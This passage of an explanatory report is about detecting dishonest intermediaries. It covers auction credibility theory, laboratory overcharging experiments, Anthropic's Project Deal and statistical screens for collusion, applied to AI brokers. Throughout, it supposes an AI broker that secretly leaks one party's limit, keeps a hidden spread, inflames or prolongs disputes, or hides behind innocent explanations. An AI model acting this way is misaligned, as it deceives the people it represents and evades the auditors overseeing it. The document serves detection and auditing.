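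Automatic scores for single messages are unreliable, however. When Hale and Gratch compared their model's labels with human ratings of 50 messages, the correlation for anger was 0.58, so the labels explained only about a third of the variation in the human ratings. The labels and ratings for fear and sadness were almost unrelated. Random errors matter less over hundreds of messages, but if a scorer consistently labels one party's blunt style as anger, adding more messages won't correct the error. A person should check any message on which an accusation depends.

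Some inflammatory remarks are polite and contain no hostile words, such as "They were surprised to hear about your money problems". When the intermediary adds a remark of its own, such as "between us, I doubt they respect you", the auditor has no original to compare it with and has to look for anything the other side said that could support it. Neither problem arises if the intermediary only delivers messages unchanged, but it can still do harm by choosing which ones to deliver.

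### Letting some parties talk directly

Another method is to send a random share of disputes, perhaps one in five, to a direct chat without the intermediary. Random assignment should make the two groups similar at the start. If the disputes that go through the intermediary become more hostile, last longer or collapse more often, the intermediary is probably the cause. Hale and Gratch made a comparison of this kind by including a group without a mediator, although the buyer in every dispute was a language model.

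Such a test needs many disputes. If 54% of direct talks end in deadlock, an investigator would need about 375 disputes in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 64%. A large online marketplace could collect that many quickly, but a family mediation service might need years. Direct contact could also be dangerous in some cases, such as those involving domestic abuse. It is sensible to leave these cases out, but the test then doesn't measure how the intermediary handles them.

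A worse outcome than direct talks doesn't prove bad intent. The honest mediators in Liu and colleagues' simulations would have failed this test whenever the parties preferred to avoid difficult topics. A good result isn't conclusive either, because an intermediary that usually calms people could inflame a few valuable disputes without changing the average much. An operator that knows about the trial could also behave well until it ends, which would be harder if the comparison ran permanently and an outside body chose the cases.

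A direct line can also help in a single dispute. If the seller phones the buyer about the insult, the buyer can say they only objected to a clause. But a seller who is angry enough may not call, or may not believe the answer.

### Checking whether disputes grow with the bill

An intermediary that earns more from each extra round has a reason to keep a dispute going. Comparing one operator's disputes before and after it changes its fees is more informative than comparing hourly services with flat-fee ones. The latter comparison would be misleading because difficult disputes may end up with services that charge by the hour.

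Suppose an operator switches from a flat fee to a charge per round, and its average dispute grows from 6 rounds to 9. Over the same period, the average dispute at a competitor that kept its flat fee grows from 6 rounds to 7. If the two services would otherwise have changed in the same way, the new fee added about 2 rounds per dispute. That assumption may be wrong, since a new fee can attract different customers. Parties who pay by the round also have a reason to finish sooner, which could hide an attempt by the intermediary to prolong the dispute. Extra rounds are sometimes worth paying for, if the parties use them to settle issues that would otherwise lead to another dispute.

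With an AI intermediary, the effect may take months to appear, because the model may have no information about how the operator charges and may behave as before until the operator gives it new instructions or retrains it. An investigator should therefore also find out what the operator rewards when developing the system. If the operator selects versions that produce more messages or more returning users, it could end up with one that prolongs disputes, even if nobody asked for that.

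The comparison would miss an intermediary that inflames a dispute to help one side, because its fee might be the same whether or not it does this. Paying mediators for a deal doesn't guarantee one either. In Hale and Gratch's experiment, 58% of the disputes with human mediators ended in deadlock, even though the mediators could earn a bonus of $1.50 to $3.00 only if the parties reached a deal.

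## Why neither side can detect it alone

Most of the checks described so far need records from both sides, such as what the buyer paid and what the seller received, so a party with only their own records usually can't do them. In *Credible Auctions*, Akbarpour and Li (2020) worked out when a dishonest operator can rely on each party seeing only their own side. Their main results concern auctioneers who sell a single item, but they note that the same definitions apply to any mediator who runs a set procedure. Neither their theory nor the work that builds on it was designed for language models.

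### Innocent explanations

Suppose an auctioneer phones the bidders one at a time. She asks each a question, and at the end she tells each bidder whether they have won and what they owe. She can misquote one bidder to another because no bidder hears the other calls.

Suppose an auctioneer promises a second-price auction and receives bids of 100 and 60. The winner should pay 60, but the auctioneer charges 99. The winner would have seen the same thing in an honest auction where a rival bid 99. The loser sees only that a bid of 60 lost, as it would have in an honest auction. An "innocent explanation", in Akbarpour and Li's term, is an honest course of events that fits everything a participant saw. A departure from the promised rules is safe if every participant always has an innocent explanation.

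In symbols, let θ be everyone's private information, such as the most that each bidder would pay. Participant i's own part is θ<sub>i</sub>, and everyone else's is θ<sub>−i</sub>. S is the conduct that the operator promised, and Ŝ is what it does instead. Finally, o<sub>i</sub> is everything that participant i observes, which includes their messages with the operator and the part of the outcome that they can see. Then Ŝ is safe if, for every i and every θ, there is some θ′<sub>−i</sub> such that

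o<sub>i</sub>(Ŝ, θ) = o<sub>i</sub>(S, (θ<sub>i</sub>, θ′<sub>−i</sub>))

In other words, each participant sees something that an honest operator would also have produced if the other participants' private information had been different. A procedure is credible if the operator's expected payoff, E[u], is at least as high when it keeps its promise as under any safe deviation:

E[u(S, θ)] ≥ E[u(Ŝ, θ)] for every safe Ŝ

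*Vertical Contracting with Informational Opportunism* (Dequiedt and Martimort, 2015) studies a related problem, in which a manufacturer deals separately with several retailers and manipulates what it learns from each.

An innocent explanation only has to be possible, even if it is unlikely. Suppose a rival's bid is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 99. An honest auctioneer then charges the winner 99 in one sale out of 100. If one auctioneer in ten is a cheat who always charges 99, a winner who pays 99 should be about 92% sure that the auctioneer is a cheat. But if cheats pick a price at random from 61 to 99, the winner should be only about 22% sure. Both estimates require a good idea of what rivals usually bid, which a person selling a house or settling a divorce won't have.

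Akbarpour and Li quote an auctioneer in Connecticut who admitted to charging an elderly customer his full bid on every lot, even when the second-highest bid was much lower. The customer had sent his bids by post and trusted the firm. The auctioneer's wife, who ran the business with him and could see the other bids, objected.

### The same sale seen from each side

Suppose the broker in the sale with limits of 80 and 120 promises to ask each party for its limit in confidence and propose the midpoint. An honest broker would propose 100, but this one quotes 115 to the buyer and 85 to the seller and keeps the difference.

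| | Own limit | Price they see | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer | 120 | 115 | An honest broker and a stubborn seller, who wants at least 110 |
| Seller | 80 | 85 | An honest broker and a poor buyer, who can pay at most 90 |

Each explanation fits the midpoint rule, since 115 is halfway between 110 and 120, and 85 is halfway between 80 and 90. But they can't both be true, because a seller who wants 110 and a buyer who can pay only 90 couldn't make a deal. The buyer and the seller would discover the lie as soon as they compared prices. Until then, the broker could safely take the whole surplus by quoting 120 and 80.

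Akbarpour and Li extend their definition to groups whose members share their records after the auction. A single explanation then has to fit everything the group saw, so sharing more information never gives the operator more room to cheat. But in a second-price auction, even if nine out of ten bidders compare notes, the auctioneer can still attribute the false bid of 99 to the tenth.

A sale between two parties has only two records to compare, and one party may not want to share theirs. A seller who paid the broker to push the price up to 118 is unlikely to help the buyer investigate. The broker may also have invoked someone outside the sale, for example by telling the buyer that "somebody else has offered 117". The seller may not know who else contacted the broker, and so may be unable to help the buyer disprove the claim.

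That other person may not exist. Economists call fake bidders "shills". Komo, Kominers and Roughgarden (2024), in *Shill-Proof Auctions*, prove that an auction with the stronger of two kinds of protection against shills must also be credible, but a credible auction is only sure to have the weaker kind. So even publishing every bid after the sale doesn't fully solve the problem if the operator can invent bidders.

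### At most two properties out of three

Some procedures remove the incentive to cheat, even though the bidders never share information with each other. In a first-price auction, the winner pays their own bid, so a winner who bid 100 and is billed any other amount knows at once that something is wrong.

An ascending auction, in which the price rises until only one bidder is left, works differently. Suppose two bidders each have a limit that is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. The bidding starts at 50, which is the best minimum price for a seller who has no use for the item. One bidder quits at 60, so the other should win at about that price. The auctioneer could pretend that the first bidder is still in and push the price to 70. But she knows only that the remaining bidder's limit is between 60 and 100, so there is a one-in-four chance that this bidder quits and she loses the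 sale. Pretending earns her 52.50 on average (three-quarters of 70), compared with a certain 60.

This depends on a well-chosen minimum price. If the bidding started at zero and the first bidder quit at 30, pretending otherwise until the price reached 50 would succeed five times out of seven and earn 35.70 on average, so lying would be profitable.

Akbarpour and Li prove that an auction designed to earn the highest expected revenue can have at most two of these properties:

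- It is static, meaning that each bidder makes a single sealed bid.
- It is strategy-proof, meaning that bidders do best by acting on their true values, whatever the others do.
- It is credible.

| Auction | Static | Strategy-proof | Credible |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-price | Yes | No | Yes |
| Second-price | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ascending | No | Yes | Yes |

This trilemma assumes that each bidder's value is private and independent of the others', that all the values come from the same distribution, and that only the winner pays. The distribution must meet a technical condition called regularity. The trilemma also assumes that the auctioneer communicates with each bidder privately and wants to maximize revenue. If the bidders instead announced their bids publicly at the same time, she could not misquote them.

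The first-price auction is credible when the auctioneer cares only about revenue, but not when a bidder can bribe her. This is a serious limitation for anyone worried about double-dealing. Suppose one bidder offers 100, and another offers 60 and secretly pays the auctioneer 10. The auctioneer sells to the second bidder and tells the first that somebody bid more. Both bidders' records look innocent. If the auctioneer is selling on behalf of an owner for a 2% commission, she gives up 0.80 in commission and gains the bribe of 10. The owner loses 40 and, if the auctioneer reports only the winning bid, sees what looks like a weak auction.

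Protecting bidders' privacy can also make cheating easier. *Protecting Losers Undermines Auction Credibility* (Nakamura and Okamoto, 2026) considers second-price auctions in which the seller asks private questions and must not learn how far the low bids fall below the price. Suppose three bidders have values of 100, 10 and 1. To protect the lowest bidder, the seller can start at the top and ask who would pay 100, then 99, and so on until a second bidder says yes. She stops at 10 and never learns the lowest bidder's value. But she learned that the first bidder would pay 100 before she found the honest price of 10, so she can safely charge him 100 and claim that a rival had the same value.

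Asking bidders about their values from the lowest up can keep the seller honest if she has to sell the item, but it reveals the lowest bidder's value. Nakamura and Okamoto prove that, with at least three bidders and three possible values, no deterministic procedure of this kind can both keep the low bidders' values private and rule out safe deviations that sometimes raise revenue and never lower it. An AI broker that promises to learn as little as possible may therefore still be able to cheat.

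### When the operator has a secret of its own

Akbarpour and Li assume that every bidder knows the minimum price that would be best for the seller. Banchio, Skrzypacz and Yang (2025), in *Dynamic Threats to Credible Auctions*, drop this assumption. A seller may have private costs, as when a freight broker alone knows the lowest price it would accept. In that case, even the revenue-maximising first-price auction is no longer credible.

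Their example is easier to follow with amounts multiplied by 60. Two bidders each value an item at 60 or 120, with equal probability. The seller's cost is 0 or 42. A low-cost seller should invite bids of 60 or 100, and a high-cost seller should accept only 120. Bidders with the higher value choose the higher bid available.

Suppose a low-cost seller approaches the first bidder honestly and receives a bid of 100. If she treats the second bidder honestly too, she always ends up with 100. But she can tell the second bidder that her costs are high and that she will accept only 120. Half the time the second bidder agrees, and otherwise she still has the bid of 100, so her average revenue rises to 110. The second bidder cannot tell that the costs are invented, and the first sees an ordinary auction.

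The seller can also cheat in the other direction. If the earlier bidders all refuse a high minimum price, she can quietly lower it for the last one, who bids as if the competition were still strong. Sellers may lose from this in the end, because bidders who expect such tricks will bid less.

Banchio and colleagues prove that when the seller has private costs, no sealed-bid procedure can be both credible and as profitable as possible. An ascending auction can be both because the seller can always return to the first bidder, so she does better by letting the two bidders compete than by inventing a minimum price for the second.

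Public announcements can keep the seller from manipulating a first-price auction. She could publish the minimum price before talking to anyone. She could also announce that she will accept bids only at noon on Sunday, so that she can't use one person's bid to set another's terms. Similarly, an AI broker could show both parties the same written terms before either reveals a limit.

### Secret offers to one bidder

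Announcing a minimum price doesn't help if the seller has already made a private deal with one bidder. In the same example, a low-cost seller could tell the first bidder, "Bid 88.80 instead of 100, and I'll publicly demand 120. If the other bidder won't pay that, I'll sell to you privately for 88.80." If the first bidder values the item at only 60, the seller runs the ordinary auction.

For a first bidder with the higher value, the average results are:

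| | Honest auction | With the secret offer | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seller | 100.00 | 104.40 | +4.40 |
| First bidder | 15.00 | 15.60 | +0.60 |
| Second bidder | 5.00 | 0 | −5.00 |

The seller and the first bidder gain 5 between them, all of it from the second bidder. The first bidder knows that the seller has broken the rules, so this isn't a safe deviation, but the first bidder profits and has no reason to report it. The second bidder sees only a high minimum price, which an honest seller with high costs would also have set.

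Banchio and colleagues call a procedure "strongly credible" if it also rules out any secret offer that benefits both the seller and one bidder. The best ascending auction passes this test, while the first-price auction can fail it even with public announcements. The test covers only offers made before the seller has heard from any bidder, so it wouldn't cover a broker that learns both parties' limits and then offers one of them a better deal.

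### Bargaining in free text

Brokers and mediators rarely follow rules as precise as an auction's. A safe deviation is defined by comparing what an operator did with what it promised. If a broker promised the midpoint between two limits, an investigator who knows both limits can calculate the honest price. If it promised only to "help you reach a deal", honest conduct could produce any price from 80 to 120 and almost any conversation. The two records would still expose a hidden spread, but if both show a price of 118, an investigator can't tell from them whether the broker leaked the buyer's limit or the seller bargained well.

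*Very Credible Auction* (Sornwanee, 2026) analyses informal dealings in which a platform gathers information through conversation and users don't know the rules or can't enforce them. Even a first-price auction fails in this setting. Suppose two bidders have values spread evenly between 0 and 100. Each would normally bid half their value, so a bid of 50 reveals a value of 100. The platform can ignore that bid and come back later, perhaps under another name, with a final offer to sell at 99. The bidder is better off accepting, so bidding 50 doesn't limit what they pay. A buyer who tells an AI broker about an urgent deadline gives it the same kind of information.

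In Sornwanee's model with one buyer, the platform charges 50 whatever the buyer tells it. Every buyer would give any answer that reliably led to a lower price, so the answers stop carrying useful information. That would remove the main benefit of a trusted intermediary, which is that people can safely tell it the truth.

Free text does give an investigator one advantage, because a lie told in words may contain details that somebody can check, while a false bid of 99 is only a number. If a broker writes that "a garage in Leeds has offered 112", the buyer can phone the garage. A cautious broker would stick to vaguer claims, such as "there's a lot of interest".

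### What people do when they can overcharge

The theory assumes that operators cheat whenever it is profitable and safe. *Credibility in Second-Price Auctions* (Dianat and Freer, 2023) tested this with human sellers in a laboratory. Each auction had one seller and two buyers, whose values for the item were random whole numbers from 0 to 100. People played ten rounds with new, anonymous partners each time, so nobody could build a reputation.

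In the main version, the rules set the price at the lower bid, but the buyers knew that the seller saw both bids and could charge the winner anything up to the winner's own bid. If sellers always charged the maximum, the auction would work like a first-price auction, and buyers should bid the same in both.

| Auction | Predicted bid, as a share of value | Actual bid | Average price |
|---|---|---|---|
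| First-price | 0.50 | 0.74 | 50 |
| Second-price, seller can overcharge | 0.50 | 0.83 | 53 |
| Second-price, computer enforces the rules | 1.00 | 1.01 | 36 |

The buyers' bids fell between those in the other two auctions, as if they expected some overcharging but not the maximum, which was roughly right. Of the 48 sellers, 45 overcharged at least once and 23 did so every time. On average, sellers took 60% of the gap between the two bids, and only six took all of it in every round. Sellers were also more likely to overcharge when the gap was larger.

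A separate honesty test would not have identified most of these sellers. Dianat and Freer showed each of the 48 sellers a random number from 1 to 10, asked them to report it, and paid more for higher reports. 43 told the truth, so at least 40 sellers were honest on this test and also overcharged a buyer.

To find out why sellers held back, Dianat and Freer ran another version with 72 new people. The sellers had the same powers, but the instructions no longer gave a rule for setting the price. These sellers took 27 percentage points more of the gap, and buyers' bids fell to 0.75 of their value, almost the same as in a first-price auction. The sellers in the main version seem to have held back partly because they disliked breaking a stated rule. If the same is true of human brokers, a specific promise such as "I will propose the midpoint" may restrain them more than a general promise to be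 fair. The experiment doesn't show whether it would restrain a language model.

The buyers in this experiment knew the seller might cheat, so they could protect themselves by bidding less. People who believe an AI broker is neutral have no such warning. If the buyers had trusted the sellers and bid their full values, sellers would have had more to take. The average gap between the two bids would have been about 33 tokens, compared with 28 when both bid 0.83 of their value.

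### Worse prices that seemed fair

People can also get a worse deal without noticing even when nobody has cheated them. In December 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, set up a small market among its employees. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes how Claude interviewed 69 of them about what they wanted to buy and sell, and gave each an AI agent with $100 to spend. The agents bargained in free text, without a set procedure, and didn't consult their owners. The employees exchanged real goods based on only one run, in which the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

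Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel. In two runs, including the real one, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller on average, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. These differences are large given that the median price was $12. A broken folding bike sold for $65 with an Opus seller and $38 with a Haiku seller, though it had the same owner and the same buyer both times.

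Participants hardly noticed. They rated the fairness of individual deals from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other), and deals by Opus agents averaged 4.05, compared with 4.06 for Haiku agents. Participants also saw their results from all four runs side by side, without knowing which model had represented them. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

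An average fairness rating near 4 could come from lopsided deals in both directions, because the scale runs from unfair to one party to unfair to the other. The participants were volunteers trading inexpensive goods with colleagues, and they might have looked more closely at the sale of a house. Only 52 of the 69 finished the survey.

The Haiku agents were weaker, but each agent in the experiment represented one person and none secretly worked for the other side. The experiment therefore doesn't show how well people would detect double-dealing. It does suggest that people may not recognise a bad price, and a disloyal agent could produce the same bad price on purpose. If the person it represented complained, the operator could offer another innocent explanation, that the model was weak.

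An operator could even favour one side without any dishonest messages. Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), a more controlled experiment in which agents traded books, found that the choice of model affected negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did. A company that supplies agents to both the buyer and the seller could give the stronger model to whichever client brings it more business. Both agents might negotiate honestly and as well as they can, and both parties would see the same price. Even if the buyer and the seller compared their full transcripts, they might find nothing wrong unless they also knew which model each had been given.

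## Statistical signs in many past deals

One lopsided deal nearly always has an innocent explanation, but a hundred from the same broker may not. Economists have spent decades looking for such patterns in auction records, using tests called screens to pick out suspicious deals that need a closer look. Most screens are designed to detect bidders who conspire with each other, and a few to detect an auctioneer who helps a favoured bidder. All the data come from ordinary auctions, so using a screen on an AI broker would extend the method to a related setting.

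Many of the studies use procurement auctions, in which firms bid to do a job, such as resurfacing a road, and the lowest bid wins. The members of a bidding ring decide beforehand who will win, and the others submit "cover bids", which are high enough to lose but make the auction look competitive. A firm that wants to lose doesn't have to work out what the job would cost, and that carelessness can show in its bids.

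### Four tests for bidding rings

One test compares a firm's bids with its costs. Porter and Zona used it in *Ohio School Milk Markets* (1999), a study of dairies that bid to supply schools in the 1980s. Milk is expensive to haul, so an honest dairy should bid higher for schools farther from its plant. The suspected dairies tended to bid lower on distant contracts. That makes sense if they had agreed not to compete for nearby schools but had to compete for distant ones. Porter and Zona estimated that collusion raised prices by about 6.5% on average. Their method needs good cost data and a comparison group of firms that are probably honest, which doesn't exist if every firm is in the ring.

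Bajari and Ye (2003), in *Deciding Between Competition and Collusion*, worked out conditions that a set of bids meets if, and only if, a model of competing firms could have produced it. Two of these are useful as tests:

- Bids should be independent once the economist has allowed for costs. If firm A bids 5% more than its costs predict on exactly the jobs where firm B does too, the firms may be coordinating.
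- Firms should be interchangeable. If a rival opens a depot near the job, firm A should cut its bid by the same amount whichever rival it is. If A responds to every rival except B, then A and B may be partners.

Bajari and Ye applied their method to bids by construction firms in the American Midwest. They also asked industry experts to estimate the firms' costs, and used the estimates to compare how well competition and collusion explained the bids. The independence test can wrongly flag honest firms when they all know something the economist doesn't, such as that the site is on a steep hill. It can also miss a careful ring. If every bidder is in the ring and adds 10% to its honest bid, the bids will look as independent as before.

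A third sign is prices that hardly vary. Abrantes-Metz, Froeb and colleagues (2006), in *A Variance Screen for Collusion*, studied the price of frozen fish sold to the US military during and after a bid-rigging conspiracy. When the conspiracy collapsed, the average price fell by 16%, and the standard deviation, a measure of how much prices varied, rose by more than 200%. They then looked for pockets of unusually stable petrol prices around Louisville and found none. Stable prices can also have an innocent cause, such as stable costs or a published price list that everyone follows.

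The fourth test looks for bids that should be there and aren't. Chassang, Kawai and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Screens for Non-Competitive Bidding in Procurement Auctions*, examined about 7,100 auctions held by Japanese cities and 78,000 held by a national ministry. For each bid, they calculated the margin by which it won or lost:

Δ = (own bid − lowest rival bid) / reserve price

The reserve price here is the most the buyer will pay. If it is 100 and the bids are 94, 97 and 99, the winner has a Δ of −3%, and the losers have 3% and 5%. In a competitive market with many auctions, some should be very close, but in both sets of Japanese auctions, very few bids lost by a very small margin.

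A winning bid with no close rival is suspicious because the winner could have asked for more. Suppose a firm bids 95 and wins 20% of the time, so it collects 19 per auction on average. If it could bid 96 and still win 19.8% of the time, it would collect slightly more and do less work. A competing firm should therefore raise its bid, whatever its costs are. In general, if firms are competing, raising a bid by 1% must reduce the chance of winning by at least 1% of its former level. In parts of the Japanese data, a small increase would hardly have reduced the chance of winning.

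Chassang and colleagues also found that firms could have gained by bidding less. In the city auctions, a 2% cut would have made a firm about 4.5 times as likely to win. For a firm bidding 100, that cut would be profitable unless the job cost it more than about 97. The losing bids were therefore bunched fairly close to the winning bid, with a gap just above it. A ring might leave such a gap on purpose, since a cover bid that came in too low would win by mistake.

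The best evidence that the gap is related to collusion comes from four groups of firms that Japan's competition authority accused of rigging bids. They made traffic signs, bridges, floodgates and pre-stressed concrete. After the investigation began, the gap disappeared in every group except the concrete firms, which had at first denied the charges and seem to have continued colluding for some time. But Chassang and colleagues stress that failing their test doesn't prove collusion. They assume, for example, that winning today doesn't affect a firm's future costs, but a builder with a full order book might be willing to lose.

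Machine-learning screens combine many such measures. Imhof, Viklund and Huber (2025), in *Catching Bid-rigging Cartels with Graph Attention Neural Networks*, used data from 13 markets in seven countries, training a neural network on some markets and testing it on others. It was right 80% to 90% of the time in the test markets, depending on its settings. Such a program can learn only from bid-rigging rings already caught, and cleverer rings may behave differently. There is no comparable set of dishonest AI brokers to train a program on.

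### When the auctioneer helps one bidder

A corrupt auctioneer is more like a dishonest broker than a bidding ring is, because the auctioneer and the broker each learn everyone's secrets and use them for one side. Lengwiler and Wolfstetter (2006), in *Corruption in Procurement Auctions*, describe two bargains an auctioneer can strike after opening the bids. Suppose the two lowest bids are 90 and 97. For a bribe, the auctioneer can let the lowest bidder raise its bid to 97, or let the other firm lower its bid to 90 and take the contract. They consider this very hard to detect, since only two parties have hard evidence of it. But both bargains close the gap between the two bids, so over many auctions they should produce more near ties than honest bidding would.

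In Japan the suspicious sign was too few near ties, but *Bidder collusion*, a theoretical paper, shows that some rings can work only if several members submit bids close together. An investigator who counted any unusual gap between bids as evidence would therefore find something to report in almost any market. It is better to decide which scheme to look for, and what pattern it should leave, before seeing the data.

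Ingraham, in *A Test for Collusion between a Bidder and an Auctioneer in Sealed-Bid Auctions*, studied a real case at the New York City School Construction Authority, which awarded about $1 billion of work a year by sealed bids. One of its auctioneers rigged some of the auctions with a bidder. A corrupt auctioneer can use a trick called the "magic number", which Lengwiler and Wolfstetter (2010) describe in *Auctions and Corruption*, citing Ingraham's earlier work. The favoured bidder submits an empty envelope, and the auctioneer supplies a winning figure after seeing the other bids.

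Ingraham derived a regression to test for cheating between a bidder and an auctioneer. A regression estimates how one quantity changes with another while holding the rest constant. A simple version for this purpose might be:

gap = a + b × (number of bidders) + c × (spread of the losing bids) + d × (suspect auctioneer)

Here "gap" is the difference between the two lowest bids, as a percentage, and the last term is 1 if the suspect ran the auction and 0 otherwise. If similar auctions have an average gap of 4% under other auctioneers and 1% under the suspect, d is −3. Auctions with more bidders tend to have smaller gaps anyway, so without the middle terms, a suspect who happened to run the busiest auctions would look guilty.

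Ingraham first compared the lots known to be rigged with all the others and found that the cheating had significantly distorted the bids, so its effects could be detected statistically. This comparison was easier than finding an unknown cheat, because Ingraham already knew which lots to look at.

Ingraham then compared individual auctioneers' lots before and after news of the scandal broke. Bidding changed significantly for two of them, at the 10% level, and Ingraham concluded that the cheating may not have been limited to the auctioneer who was charged. However, a test at the 10% level flags one honest auctioneer in ten, so testing ten honest auctioneers would have a 26% chance of flagging at least two. A scandal can also change how people bid in honest auctions, for example by attracting firms that had assumed they could not win. The result justified investigating the two auctioneers, but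 it was weak evidence against either.

Bid times can reveal a leak that prices don't. A bidder who expects the auctioneer to reveal rival bids will wait until the others have bid. In an honest sealed-bid auction, the order of bids should have little to do with who wins, so the last of five similar bidders should win 20% of the time. If leaks affected one auction in ten, and the favoured bidder always waited and won, the last bidder would win 28% of the time. *Detecting Auctioneer Corruption* analyses 4.3 million procurement auctions held in Russia between 2011 and 2016. It finds an abnormal link between bidding last and winning, and estimates that leaks affected more than 10% of the auctions.

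Officials can also rig a contest before any bids arrive. In a study of public procurement in China, Chen developed statistical tools to detect scoring rules written to suit a chosen winner, and estimated that 65% of the auctions were corrupt. Procurement experts who then reviewed the rules had a 91% probability of recognising a flagged rule as suspicious. This check is useful because the experts judged the documents while the tools worked from data, but it can't show how many corrupt auctions both missed.

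### What to measure in a broker's deals

A broker usually handles one buyer and one seller at a time, so there may be no losing bids to study. The two parties' limits can take their place. An auditor with access to the records could calculate three figures for each deal:

| Figure | In the sale between 80 and 120 | What it might expose |
|---|---|---|
| The price's position between the floor and the ceiling | 50% at a price of 100, and 95% at 118 | A bias towards one side |
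| What the buyer paid, minus what the seller received and any disclosed fee | 30, if the buyer pays 115 and the seller gets 85 | A hidden spread |
| How far the price is below the buyer's ceiling | 1.7% at a price of 118 | A leak of the buyer's limit |

The position is the price minus the floor, divided by the ceiling minus the floor. At 118, that is 38 divided by 40.

The second figure should be zero in every sale, so a single exception is enough to ask about, with little need for statistics. An average could hide such exceptions, as with the changing cut on Google's exchange.

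The third figure has a literary precedent. In 1797 Goethe wanted to find out what his poem *Hermann and Dorothea* was worth to the publisher Vieweg. He gave his lawyer, Böttiger, a sealed note with the lowest price he would take, and asked Vieweg to send Böttiger a bid. If the bid was at least as high as Goethe's price, Vieweg would get the poem and pay that price. Vieweg therefore had no reason to bid less than he thought the poem was worth. But Böttiger opened the note and told Vieweg the price, as Lengwiler and Wolfstetter recount, and Vieweg bid exactly that amount.

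On its own, the match between Vieweg's offer and Goethe's secret limit would have been suspicious but not conclusive, because an honest publisher might also have chosen a round number like 1,000 talers. Böttiger's surviving letter to Vieweg settles the matter. If Böttiger had handled a hundred manuscripts, and publishers had repeatedly offered exactly the secret limit, at figures such as 730 or 1,145 talers, an investigator could have reached the same conclusion without the letter.

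The independence test also has a counterpart. A seller who doesn't know the buyer's ceiling can't base a demand on it directly. An auditor could therefore collect the sellers' demands from many deals and run a regression:

seller's demand = a + b × (market value) + c × (buyer's offers so far) + d × (buyer's secret ceiling)

If nothing has leaked, d should be close to zero. If d is 0.5, sellers ask for 5 more when the buyer's secret ceiling is 10 higher, given the same offers and market value. The auditor should use only demands that sellers made before the broker proposed a price. An honest broker who proposes the midpoint calculates it from the buyer's ceiling, so any demand made in response will also be related to the ceiling. A buyer with a high ceiling may also reveal it by sounding eager, which would raise d without any leak by the broker.

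### Fourteen deals close to the ceiling

Suppose honest brokers close within 2% of the buyer's ceiling in 5% of their deals. With a ceiling of 120, that means a price of 117.60 or more. One broker does so in 14 of 100 deals, when an honest broker would average 5. If every deal has the same 5% chance and doesn't depend on the others, the binomial formula gives the probability that an honest broker would have 14 or more:

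P(14 or more) = Σ C(100, k) × 0.05<sup>k</sup> × 0.95<sup>100−k</sup>, for k from 14 to 100

C(100, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the 100 deals are the close ones. The total is 0.00046, or about one in 2,200.

That would be strong evidence against a broker already suspected for a separate reason. It is weaker if the auditor found the broker by screening every broker. Among 1,000 honest brokers, the expected number with 14 or more close deals is 0.46, and the chance of at least one is 37%.

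An auditor can set the bar lower to catch more cheats. Suppose there are also ten dishonest brokers, who close near the ceiling in 14% of their deals on average:

| Flag a broker with at least | Honest brokers flagged, of 1,000 | Dishonest brokers flagged, of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 close deals | 28 | 9 |
| 12 close deals | 4 | 8 |
| 14 close deals | 0 or 1 | 5 |

At the lowest threshold, about three-quarters of the flagged brokers are honest. At the highest, most are dishonest, but about half of all dishonest brokers go unflagged. The right threshold depends on what a flag leads to. If someone only reads a few transcripts, 28 false positives may be acceptable, but not if flagged brokers are publicly accused.

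An honest broker would have a 1 in 2,200 chance of producing this record. The chance that this broker is honest is a different number, because it also depends on how many brokers cheat. If ten of the brokers cheat, about 8% of those flagged at the highest bar would be honest. If only one cheats, about 46% would be, even though the test and the broker's record are the same.

### Honest reasons for the same pattern

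The calculation depends on the 5% rate being accurate for every honest broker. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 honest brokers work in markets where goods are scarce, so 10% of their deals close near the ceiling. Each of these brokers would have a 12% chance of reaching 14 such deals. The screen would flag about 12 of them and usually none of the other 900. Nearly all its false positives would come from a difference between markets that the auditor had overlooked.

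Some sales can only end near the buyer's ceiling. If the seller will take no less than 118 and the buyer will pay no more than 120, every possible price is within 2% of the ceiling, including the midpoint of 119. The auditor should therefore also look at where the price falls between the two limits. A price of 118 is much more suspicious if the seller would have taken 80.

The stated ceiling may be unreliable. A buyer who sees an asking price of 118 might tell the broker "120 at most", even though they would have said 110 if the seller had asked for less. Other buyers understate their limit and later offer more. The auditor should use the limits that the parties gave before they exchanged any prices, and treat round numbers with caution.

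Differences in skill between agents can also produce lopsided deals. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had AI agents bargain with each other over consumer products. Different models got significantly different results for the people they represented, and people with weaker agents tended to get worse deals. Some agents also overspent or accepted unreasonable terms. All of this happened without a disloyal broker, as did the weaker agents' poor results in Anthropic's Project Deal. If a broker's sellers are mostly companies with strong agents and its buyers are consumers with weak ones, prices will be close to the buyers' ceilings even if the broker only carries messages.

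An auditor can partly allow for differences in the negotiators' skill by comparing deals between the same pairs of models. But this comparison would hide any favouritism in who gets the stronger model, so the auditor should do the calculation both with and without matching deals by model pair, and find out who assigned the models.

Many AI brokers may run on the same model, which would also make screening harder. Human brokers make separate mistakes, which tend to cancel out across a market, but a new version of a shared model that is slightly too helpful to sellers could raise the rate of close deals from 5% to 10% for every broker using it. The screen would then flag about 124 of 1,000 honest brokers at once. That many flags in one month suggests the model is the cause, so an auditor should group brokers by model before drawing conclusions about any of them. If the shared model has always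 favoured sellers, however, its bias is already part of the "honest" 5%, and comparing the brokers with each other won't reveal it. The variance screen would also be less reliable, since brokers that share a model may quote similar prices without any agreement.

Comparing a broker's own deals with each other avoids many of these problems. In some deals the buyer tells the broker their ceiling, and in others they tell only the auditor. A tight market or a strong seller's agent should push prices up in both kinds of deal, but the broker can leak only a ceiling it knows. Suppose 14 of 100 deals end near the ceiling when the broker knows it, compared with 5 of 100 when it doesn't. By Fisher's exact test, used earlier to compare missing claims, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 5% of the time.

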